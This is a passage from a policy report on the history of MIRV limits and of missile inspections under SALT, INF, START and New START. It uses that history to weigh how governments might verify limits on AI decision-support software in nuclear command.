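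*The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016) explains that accuracy matters more than explosive power in destroying a hardened silo, and that an attacker needs more than one warhead per silo to be confident of success. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If warheads succeed or fail independently, two of them have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). The table shows what happens if one side attacks the other's silos with two warheads each.

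| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on each side | 100 | 1,000 |
| Silos the attacker can threaten | 50 | All 100 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Missiles the defender loses | About 48 | About 96 |
| What the defender has left | 52 missiles with 52 warheads | 4 missiles with 40 warheads |
| What the attacker has left | Nothing | 80 missiles with 800 warheads |

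More generally, if each missile carries n warheads, the attacker aims k of them at each silo and each has a probability p of success, then one missile destroys on average

n × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / k

enemy missiles. When n is 1, the result can never be greater than 1, so the attacker uses up at least as many missiles as it destroys. With ten warheads and the numbers above, it is 4.8.

This is dangerous because both governments know it. Whichever fires first keeps 800 warheads to the other's 40, so in a crisis each has reason to attack and to fear that the other is about to. McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, called the silo-based MIRV a "good killer, but not a good survivor" (quoted in Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). MIRVs also strengthen the case for launch on warning, because a leader who waits may lose ten warheads with every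 silo. The Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, in the volume by Krepon and colleagues, write that Soviet planners adopted launch on warning as soon as they had the technology and never accepted that a false alarm might then start a war.

The example leaves out submarines and bombers, most of which might survive. Forty warheads could also destroy forty cities. In addition, the explosion of one warhead can wreck the next one to arrive. The first American MIRVs were poorly suited to destroying silos. The land-based Minuteman III carried three warheads of 170 kilotons each, and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried up to 14 of about 40 kilotons each. American MIRVs became a serious threat to silos only as the United States improved their accuracy and built new missiles.

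American officials worried more about the Soviet SS-9, which could carry seven times the payload of a Minuteman. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the Soviet Union could fit each SS-9 with eight warheads by 1978. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American silo.

### The tests and the talks

President Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Its main justification was that many warheads could overwhelm anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which the Soviet Union began building around Moscow. MIRVs were also a cheap way to hit more targets without buying more missiles.

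| Date | The weapon | The talks |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 | | Johnson proposes talks on freezing offensive and defensive weapons |
| August 1968 | First American MIRV flight test, on the 16th | Soviet troops invade Czechoslovakia days later, and plans to open talks collapse |
| June 1969 | Seven Minuteman tests completed, 21 more planned within a year | Nixon's officials argue over a MIRV ban |
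| November 1969 | | Talks open in Helsinki; neither side raises MIRVs |
| April 1970 | The United States can already deploy without further tests | The two sides make incompatible MIRV proposals in Vienna |
| Later in 1970 | The United States completes its tests and deploys the Minuteman III | Stalemate on MIRVs |
| May 1972 | | The two governments sign agreements that leave MIRVs free |
| 1973 to 1975 | The Soviet Union tests and deploys MIRVs | In November 1974 the two leaders agree on a high ceiling |

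The Soviet Union caused the first delay because it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1966 and did not want to lock in that disadvantage. When Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in New Jersey in 1967, Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson brought up strategic weapons. Kosygin agreed to talks a year later, and Johnson's instructions to the American delegation left room for a MIRV ban, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed one. But Johnson ran out of time, and after the 1968 election his defence secretary, Clark Clifford, predicted that the new administration might need a year to get back to the same point, which it did.

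American engineers kept testing that year. Gerard Smith, who headed the arms control agency and would lead the American delegation, proposed that both sides "stop where we are" on missiles, defences and MIRVs. Senator Edward Brooke called for an immediate moratorium on testing. Time's *A Season for Reason* reported before the talks that the MIRV was "practically operational" and that this would make an agreement much harder. But Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". He barred Smith's delegation from raising them in Helsinki.

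A ban would be easiest to check at the testing stage. Satellites can photograph a silo but cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. In a flight test, the bus has to manoeuvre in space and release its warheads where radars can track them, and a military will not rely on the system until it has been tested many times. Spiers (1970) concluded in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a secret State Department memorandum written a month before the Vienna talks, that a ban on deployment alone would need inspectors to examine missiles at random, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. A ban on flight tests could work without inspectors, but it would have to cover every kind of multiple warhead, so that nobody could develop MIRVs under another name, and preferably confine missile tests to announced firings on agreed ranges.

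But the memorandum reported that the United States had done enough testing to deploy its MIRVs with confidence, while the Soviet Union had not. A test ban would therefore have stopped only the Soviet Union. Spiers considered this a problem of negotiation, not verification, "at least so far as we are concerned". For the Soviet Union, verification was a problem too, because the Americans could watch for Soviet tests, but the Soviets could not use satellites to determine whether the United States had put its finished MIRVs on its missiles.

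### Two proposals that could not meet

The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970) ordered officials to prepare four options for the talks in Vienna, only one of which included a MIRV ban. The Americans eventually proposed a ban on testing and deployment that allowed production and required on-site inspections. The Soviets responded with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and did not include inspections.

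Each side's proposal protected its own position. Under the American plan, the United States could have stockpiled a weapon it had already tested, while the Soviet Union could not have flight-tested one. The Soviet plan would have allowed testing, the only one of the three activities that outsiders could easily observe. That would have given Soviet engineers time to catch up, and Washington could not have checked what Soviet factories were making.

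The White House seems to have wanted its own proposal to fail. According to Kieninger, Nixon and Kissinger added the inspections to satisfy Congress with an offer that Moscow was sure to reject. Michael Krepon, one of the editors of the MIRV volume, recalls in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that they also wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and dismantle some early-warning radars. This had some technical basis, because American officials feared that the Soviet Union might secretly turn its air defences into missile defences, which single warheads might not get through. But Kissinger's own science advisers and a presidential advisory committee under the former diplomat John McCloy both told the White House that it could monitor a MIRV ban without inspections.

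A member of the American delegation later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the delegation had asked Washington for permission to add a production ban to its proposal and been refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban even though the Americans were ahead. This evidence is second-hand, and the Soviet government might have been unwilling to give up the MIRVed version of its heavy missile, which it had approved in 1969. Nixon could have made an offer to find out, but he chose not to.

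### What the 1972 agreements limited

The Interim Agreement, one of two agreements signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The Defense Department's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* points out that the agreement limited neither MIRVs nor warheads, and that American officials thought their lead in both compensated for having fewer launchers. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles would carry some 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. This comparison assumed that the Soviet Union had no MIRVs. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), White House briefing notes from that May, already included the point that Moscow could catch up in MIRVs while Washington could not catch up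 in missiles.

The other agreement, the ABM Treaty, limited defences against missiles. According to the reference entry *SALT Treaties*, it allowed each country two sites, later cut to one, with 100 launchers at each, and banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States briefly operated a site in North Dakota.

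The earlier example shows why both countries stayed almost undefended. After a first strike with MIRVs, the defender has 40 warheads left. A hundred good interceptors might stop most of those, though they could do little against the original 1,000. Missile defences therefore help a country that strikes first much more than one that waits to be attacked, and a rival that sees them being built will want more warheads to get through. Under the logic of mutual vulnerability, each government kept its defences small, which left its own cities open to retaliation and so gave the other less reason to fear a first strike.

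The treaty was possible partly because neither side had much to give up. The Moscow system had 64 launchers in 1970, and the American system, Safeguard, had kept its funding in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. The Soviet Union wanted to avoid an expensive race, and in December 1970 it proposed an agreement on defences alone, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. The United States insisted on some limits on offensive missiles as well. Satellites could check compliance because missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build. American satellites later found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down.

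Limiting defences removed the original military reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them. According to Cameron, Thomas Schelling, who had welcomed the 1972 agreements, complained in 1985 that negotiators were still arguing about numbers of weapons while neglecting accuracy and the number of warheads available for each target.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. In a 2021 paper for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman traces its end to the late 1990s, when North Korea tested a longer-range missile and American officials also worried about Iraq and Iran. The treaty suited two rivals with large arsenals but did not address the threat from a third country with a few missiles. President Bill Clinton could not persuade Russia to amend it to allow a limited defence, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

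### Kissinger's regret

In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads during the Interim Agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Less than a year later he was looking for a way to stop the Soviet Union from deploying them. *SALT MIRV Limitations*, his memorandum to Nixon from the spring of 1973, set out several options, and Nixon chose a freeze on land-based MIRVs. The freeze would have left the United States with the 350 land-based MIRVed missiles it already had and the Soviet Union with none.

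Leonid Brezhnev rejected the idea in May. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". He considered offering to cancel a new bomber or submarine in return for Soviet restraint, but by then the Soviet programme was well under way. The Soviet Union first deployed MIRVs in 1974 or 1975 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its heavy SS-18 missiles carried eight warheads and later ten.

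In November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed at Vladivostok to allow each side up to 1,320 MIRVed missiles. On 3 December, Kissinger told reporters he regretted not having thought more carefully, when the talks began, about where MIRVs would lead. Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk, doubts that the problem was a lack of thought, and a memorandum Kissinger sent Nixon in July 1970 supports him. It explained that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union built its own MIRVs.

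The Vladivostok limit went into the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never approved. Negotiators began to reverse the MIRV buildup with the START I treaty of 1991. START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never came into force. The Russian parliament had made its approval conditional on the ABM Treaty surviving, and in June 2002, a day after the American withdrawal from that treaty took effect, Moscow announced that it was no longer bound by START II.

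Peterson's *The Second Coming of MIRVs* (2016) reports that the United States, acting on its own, had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each to give an enemy less reason to strike first. Also in 2016, Krepon and colleagues found that land-based MIRVs carried most of Russia's strategic warheads and that China had begun to deploy them.

### Why there was no ban

Slow diplomacy is the simplest explanation for the failure, and it accounts for part of it. By June 1969, American engineers had carried out or scheduled 28 Minuteman tests. Three-quarters of these fell in the following twelve months, while officials were preparing for the talks or taking part in them. If the talks had opened in September 1968, a test ban would have come near the start of the American programme. But the delegations still exchanged MIRV proposals before the first MIRVed missile was in service, and Nixon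 himself had delayed the talks, hoping to get Soviet help over Vietnam in return for holding them.

Bureaucratic momentum explains the Soviet deployment of MIRVs better than the American one. Two Soviet design bureaus, each with powerful patrons, developed competing MIRVed missiles. The government was supposed to choose between them after flight tests but deployed both. In the volume by Krepon and colleagues, the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long write that many US Air Force officers disliked giving up one large warhead for several small ones, and many naval officers feared that the new submarine missile would take money from ships. Civilians in the Pentagon pushed them into accepting MIRVs. But the Joint Chiefs did oppose a ban, and William Hyland, one of Kissinger's closest aides, later doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a ban and tight limits on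 missile defences.

Nixon's wish to keep an advantage explains more, and he had reasons for it beyond prestige. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, Soviet land-based missiles increased from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, while the American number stayed the same. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) reports that Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, argued in 1985 that Congress would not have paid for more missiles and that MIRVs were the only affordable response. The mistake was to assume the lead would last. A MIRV ban would have hurt the United States for a few years and then protected it from the larger Soviet missiles, as the arms control agency had predicted.

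Verification was mostly a pretext in the spring of 1970, but it became a real obstacle once the United States had finished testing its multiple-warhead missiles. A ban would then have required Soviet leaders either to trust the United States or to accept inspections, and they were willing to do neither. Nixon's choice therefore best explains why there was no ban in 1970, and the completed tests help explain why one was so hard to achieve later.

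### A flight test for software

Smith warned Nixon in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches could have a similar effect on AI, because they cover only the launch decision and leave governments free to build software that assesses warnings and proposes responses.

Limits on this software would be harder to verify than limits on MIRVs. Outsiders could have checked a MIRV ban for about two years, because engineers had to flight-test the weapon. Decision-support software may have no such period, because developers can test it indoors, as they could a launch program, and then run it beside the officers it is meant to help until their commanders trust it. A finished command post looks the same with or without the software, just as a silo looks the same whether its missile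 carries one warhead or ten, and an update can change the software overnight.

Outsiders have some clues. They can watch bombers and mobile launchers move during an exercise, but they can't see whether an officer or software assessed the simulated attack. Contracts and budgets can reveal what a military is buying, though far more of them are public in the United States than in Russia or China. A rival can also launch a test missile and watch how the other side's forces react, but it learns almost nothing about the software if they don't react. These clues might help an intelligence agency guess that a programme exists, but they are hardly enough to support a treaty.

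Whether Nixon's motive applies depends on what the AI tool does. Software that discards false missile tracks does not weaken a rival, but software that finds submarines and mobile launchers is much more like a MIRV because it threatens the weapons that allow a leader to wait before retaliating. A government that leads in such software has the same reason as Nixon to keep it out of negotiations, and may have the same regrets when its rival catches up.

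Bureaucratic momentum could matter more for AI than it did for American MIRVs. Nixon could have halted MIRVs by stopping two missile programmes. AI is more likely to enter American nuclear command through upgrades to many of its roughly 250 systems, and each upgrade may look too minor to need a president's attention. Faster diplomacy would help only if governments knew which of these upgrades they were willing to give up.

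Software has no equivalent of a missile's flight test, so governments would have to create one. They could agree on a demonstration in which one side runs its warning software on simulated data that both have seen, some of it deliberately false, while the other side watches whether the officers catch the errors. The visitors would learn whether people could overrule that program on that day, but the hosts could install a different one after they left.

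## Inspections under the INF, START and New START treaties

For the first quarter-century of nuclear arms control, neither superpower let the other inspect its missiles. Moscow refused inspections in the SALT talks because it feared espionage, as Baker notes, and the two governments relied on satellites instead. Satellites could count silos, but by the 1980s the missiles that most worried Europeans travelled on trucks, often at night. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of these missiles and let each side send inspectors to the other's bases and factory gates. START I and New START extended inspections to long-range forces.

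| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1987 | 1991 | 2010 |
| Main limits | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, counted as carrying 6,000 warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads on them; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 20 at first, then 15, then 10 | 28 | 18 |
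| Resident monitors at factory gates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ended | 2019 | 2009 | 2026 |

### How one side counted the other's missiles

Each government declared the number and type of missiles, launchers and bombers at every base, and the other sent inspectors to check. Such a detailed list is harder to fake than a national total, because a visit to one base could expose a false figure, while disproving a total would require knowledge of many bases.

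Under New START, every missile and heavy bomber also carried a unique identifier that inspectors could read and look up in a shared database. If a base borrowed a missile to reach its declared number, or swapped a declared missile for a secret one, inspectors might find the wrong identifier.

Each government had to keep the database current as its forces moved. When a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, the government had five days to report that both the missile and the silo were out of service. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, explains that such notices helped each side follow missiles by satellite. Most notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

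The two sides relied on satellites for much of the routine monitoring. They promised not to jam the satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets, and crews sometimes had to open the roofs of missile shelters so that satellites could see inside. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, recalled that the promise not to interfere was among the easiest points to settle.

Under the INF Treaty and START I, teams of 30 monitors also lived beside missile factories on the other side's territory but never went inside. Baker counts three such factories. A fence with sensors or cameras ensured that large objects left only through agreed gates, where the monitors measured them and could X-ray a container if its size left doubt about what was inside. New START's negotiators dropped the practice because it was expensive and had reportedly been of little use. They also simplified the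 procedures for destroying or converting weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the new procedures as far less demanding than START I's.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons given off by nuclear warheads. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

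New START allowed ten short-notice inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the negotiations, told senators that these visits would help deter cheating because each side would know the other could "uncover discrepancies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

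Ten visits may seem few for several hundred missiles. But suppose that Russia secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and that each visit checked one missile chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

and about 88 per cent over two years. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the yearly chance would fall to about 10 per cent, but so few extra warheads would hardly change the balance. The real odds were somewhat lower, because some visits went to bomber bases and inspectors could not reach submarines at sea.

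Inspectors visited only the other side's declared and formerly declared sites. Each government relied on satellites and spies to find secret bases. A hidden force would have needed its own factories, transport and crews, any of which might have revealed it.

### One warhead inspection, from notice to count

START I, whose text the human rights group Equipo Nizkor has put online, assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of a given type, regardless of how many each one carried. For a new type, this was the highest number its owner had tested in flight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than its assigned number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a country could reduce its total by removing some, but inspectors then had to check how many were left.

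To inspect a Russian base with missiles in silos, Washington had to give at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the base. Up to ten inspectors landed at one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examined their equipment. Within four hours, the team leader named the base in writing. Starting an hour later, no missile or large container could leave the base, no silo door could open and nobody could start work on the warheads.

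The escorts then said how many of the base's missiles were in their silos. If fewer than half were there, the Americans could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection. Otherwise the Russians had to get the Americans there within 24 hours of the base being named. When the inspectors arrived, the Russians gave them a list showing how many warheads each missile carried. The team leader picked a missile only after the briefing. This order was the most important part of the design because the Russians had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the Americans would check.

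The inspectors used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. They watched the door open from no more than about 50 metres away and kept the rim in view to make sure that no vehicle brought other warheads. The crew could then remove the missile's front section, which held the warheads, and take it to a closed room that the inspectors had already searched. The inspectors watched or sealed the room's exits.

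The crew prepared the front section out of the inspectors' sight and could cover each reentry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. The covers hid the design but could not obscure the number of vehicles. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the section from no more than five metres away and count the cones.

If the Russians described an object on the front section as a decoy or ballast, they had to show that it was not nuclear, which they could do with a neutron detector. The inspectors measured natural background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile and calculated a threshold from it. An object passed if the average of two readings was no higher than the threshold. Afterwards the inspectors searched the room again, in case the crew had taken a warhead off and hidden it. Only the hosts could take photographs, and the inspectors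 needed both governments' consent to publish what they had seen.

Inspectors learned only how many cones a missile carried, not what was inside them, and the treaty counted a cone with a conventional warhead like any other. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage. It counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could carry, partly because neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day.

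### The record of verification

In a 2023 review, Baker compared how states verified compliance with three groups of agreements: the American and Russian arms treaties, the test bans, and the treaties under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. In each group, the strictest verification system in wide use had no known major failure.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, originally carried out inspections under weaker rules. Its inspectors concentrated on the sites that a government had declared, and they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones the inspectors were visiting. Governments then negotiated a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location in a country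 that has accepted it.

The clean record is only limited evidence that inspections work. Few observers believe that Washington or Moscow ever tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught them. The inspections may have deterred cheating, or neither government may have wanted to cheat. The Additional Protocol is also largely untested against a government building a secret nuclear plant. Even where it applies, the IAEA often takes years to conclude that a country is hiding nothing. In its statement for 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of 132 countries.

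Baker also finds that the strongest systems all grew out of more limited ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to every declared site and only later looked for secret ones. Washington and Moscow opened their intermediate-range missiles to inspection before their long-range ones, which mattered more to them. Baker concludes that governments should start with a modest system for AI whose powers they can expand.

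Practice probably made governments less afraid of inspections. But the INF Treaty of 1987 and START of 1991 also depended on Gorbachev, and states agreed to the IAEA's Additional Protocol because Iraq's secret nuclear programme had been discovered. A limited inspection system for AI in nuclear command could therefore stay limited until something went badly wrong.

Baker's proposals concern the training of AI models on thousands of specialised chips, not software inside a command system. In one version, each chip would keep a tamper-evident log of its activity. The logs might cover the training of a very large model before an army installed it in a command post, but they would not show how officers used it afterwards.

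### When inspection is itself a danger

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom limit arms by agreement, when they could often reach the same balance of power as through an arms race and save money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a government could let inspectors go wherever they liked. The paper argues that inspection open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack the country that allows it.

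Their model has two states. One may arm in secret, and the other can answer by attacking, by arming in turn or by offering a deal. A deal without inspections holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In this formula, τ is the chance of detecting a secret effort in any one period, and λ is the chance that it succeeds in that period. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much more the cheat would get from success than from the deal collapsing, k is the cost of the effort, and δ, a number slightly below one, gives less weight to the future. The left side is the largest reward the cheat could lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is its expected gain.

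Inspections help by raising τ, but they may also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses. If the inspecting state learns enough about them, it will do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore requires enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying.

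Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is a clear case of inspections threatening the security of the government being inspected. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that was responsible both for hiding weapons programmes and for protecting his life. American intelligence had already used earlier inspections to help people trying to overthrow him, and he obstructed the visits that threatened him most. American leaders took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons and invaded in 2003, but he no longer had any.

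The INF Treaty is an example of how negotiators can reconcile inspections with military secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them because Soviet officers could visit American plants working on stealth technology. In the second round of talks, it proposed less access and a sensor at the factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals' secrecy concealed waste and incompetence more than military strength.

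The theory explains the case of multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) less well. In 1970, American advisers thought they could monitor a MIRV ban without inspections, which should have made a deal easier, but President Nixon wanted to keep the American lead. Coe and Vaynman respond to such cases by arguing that a government seeking superiority should still prefer to get it by agreement, because that costs less. But the weaker side would have to sign, and in 1973 Brezhnev refused to accept an American monopoly in land-based MIRVs. The trade-off better explains why governments struggle to agree on inspections than why they sometimes do not want a limit at all.

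### Software inside a command post

Missile inspections worked because a missile is large and can be in only one place at a time. Software can be copied to thousands of places, so an inspector who watches an officer delete a program learns nothing about the other copies. Monitoring factory gates, as inspectors did for missiles, wouldn't reliably detect software leaving a site, because a copy can be carried out in a pocket or sent over a network.

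A cryptographic hash is the closest software equivalent of a serial number. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could record the hash on one visit and check it on the next. A match would show that the file was the same on both days, but not that the computer had run it in between or that no other computer was sending data to the same screen.

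The speed of software is another difficulty. New START could give a base an hour to stop moving missiles before an inspection because moving one takes time and satellites may see it, but an operator might switch programs in seconds. Coe and Vaynman also assume that arming takes long enough for a state that detects it to respond. A government could keep a forbidden program in storage and start using it at the beginning of a crisis, and its rival might have no time to react.

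Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, identify a deeper problem, which is that AI has no test for harmful behaviour comparable to the neutron detector. The detector measured a physical quantity, and trained experts from any country could check the result against an agreed standard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network reaches its answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Inspectors with a complete copy of a warning program might still disagree about what it would do in a real attack.

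No government would hand over such a copy anyway. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the danger of an inspection depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place. Inspecting a missile silo reveals few of them, since satellites have already photographed the silo and a cover can hide the warhead's design. Inspecting a nuclear command post may reveal the blind spots of the warning sensors, the routes that launch orders take and the places where leaders would shelter. An enemy who knew these things could plan to destroy the command system before anyone gave an order to retaliate. The inspections in Iraq are a closer parallel than those under the INF Treaty, because inspectors in Iraq needed access to the people who kept the country's leader alive.

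The system's boundary is also hard to define. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking command across all its forces includes nuclear command. If the same software serves nuclear and conventional forces, inspectors verifying a nuclear commitment would need to examine conventional systems too.

Inspections might also stop during a crisis, when officers would depend most heavily on command software. START I let either side suspend almost the whole inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, because neither side would risk revealing where its forces had gone. A treaty on command software would almost certainly contain a similar exception.

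Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off, but none helps much here. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, but nuclear powers would have reason to distrust it because American spies infiltrated the UN teams in Iraq. Better remote sensors would make visits less necessary, but satellites cannot detect which program is running in a bunker. Agreements are also easier between open societies, but Russia and China are not open societies.

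Under the formula, a deal needs less monitoring when the gain from cheating, G, is smaller. This is somewhat encouraging for a ban on machine launch decisions, because most governments would gain little by secretly letting software launch their missiles. Weak checks might be enough for that ban, but not for limits on software that finds submarines, where G is much larger.

### What a rival could still check

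Some recent proposals focus on what governments could safely show each other. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that private companies developed much of this technology, so its standards and tests are already partly public. Negotiators could refer to these more easily than to a secret military programme. The table shows what such checks might achieve.

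| What a government could show | What a rival would learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | The rule that the government says its forces follow | Whether secret orders contradict it |
| Written procedures for duty officers | Who must confirm a warning or an order, and in what sequence | Whether crews follow them, and how much of their evidence comes from AI |
| Test standards | The errors that software must avoid before it enters service | The results, and whether the program in use is the one that passed |
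| Exercises | How a crew behaves when observers are present | Whether it behaves the same way at other times or with other software |
| A manual step in the launch process | That a person can carry out or stop that step | Whether a second route to launch avoids it |

Published doctrine is the easiest evidence for a state to provide and the weakest. The Soviet Union built Perimeter without announcing it, so a rival could not have learned about the system from Soviet public statements. A published rule is still useful because officers and legislators can cite it to oppose a programme that would break it, especially in countries where they can object in public.

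Written procedures can be more informative. A checklist that requires one officer to report what the radars show and another to report what the satellites show, before either sees the software's conclusion, would describe a real safeguard. But publishing the full checklist would reveal to an attacker which evidence the officers look for and how long they wait for it. A government could instead give a rival the order of the steps without the times and thresholds, just as covers let inspectors confirm that a warhead was present without seeing its shape.

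Test standards may be the best place to begin, because agreeing on them would require no site visits. Two governments could decide that any program for assessing missile warnings must be tested on simulated sensor failures before use, and that independent staff must record how often it reports an attack. They could start from public methods for testing commercial models, though these were not designed for missile warning. Each government would still have to trust the other's account of the results. A fully public test would also be easy to train for, so a program might pass it and still fail on an unfamiliar signal.

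Exercises would give better evidence if they followed New START's sequence, in which the host makes a declaration before the visitors choose what to inspect. The host would state in writing which decisions people make at each stage. The visitors would then choose the crew and the day at short notice, and test the crew with a false alarm it had not seen before. The host could still rehearse its crews, but preparing only one would no longer be enough. The exercise would have to take place in a training centre, because no government would let a rival feed data into its live warning network. The visitors therefore could not confirm that the live network worked in the same way.

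A manual step is the most promising of these checks because it can be physically enforced. New START required bombers converted to conventional weapons to look different from nuclear ones, and inspectors could return to check that they had not been converted back. Similarly, two governments could agree to keep warning computers electronically disconnected from the equipment that sends launch orders, so that an officer has to carry the message between them. Inspectors could check this separation at a declared site. Moving cables usually takes longer than changing a program, and inspectors could seal a cabinet so they could tell whether anyone had opened it.

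The gap, like a coded lock, would not stop an officer from acting on a false warning. Inspectors would also have to trust that no undeclared site had a working connection. Governments might first accept such visits at a retired command post or a training site, which would fit Baker's advice to start small, but these visits would reveal much less than visits to an operational post.

Perry World House adds that the pace of AI progress matters less than the pace at which armed forces can absorb it, which is slow. An agreement on procedures or manual steps could then last for years, even if the models improved every month. This is plausible for a command system whose equipment stays in service for decades. It is less reassuring about software updates, which may change how a program assesses a warning without changing the written procedure.

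### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty ended even though its verification had largely worked. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, especially by remote sensors, had been adequate. But the United States had no way to make Russia reverse the alleged violation. The Trump administration, which also objected that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned, withdrew in August 2019.

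New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. The next year the two governments extended the treaty to February 2026, the latest date it allowed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and a year later suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but American inspectors could no longer count its weapons on site.

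New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough now that China was expanding its own. It also doubts that a model built for two superpowers can work for three. The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but neither has inspectors to count the warheads on the other's missiles, many of which have room for more.

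## American and Chinese statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

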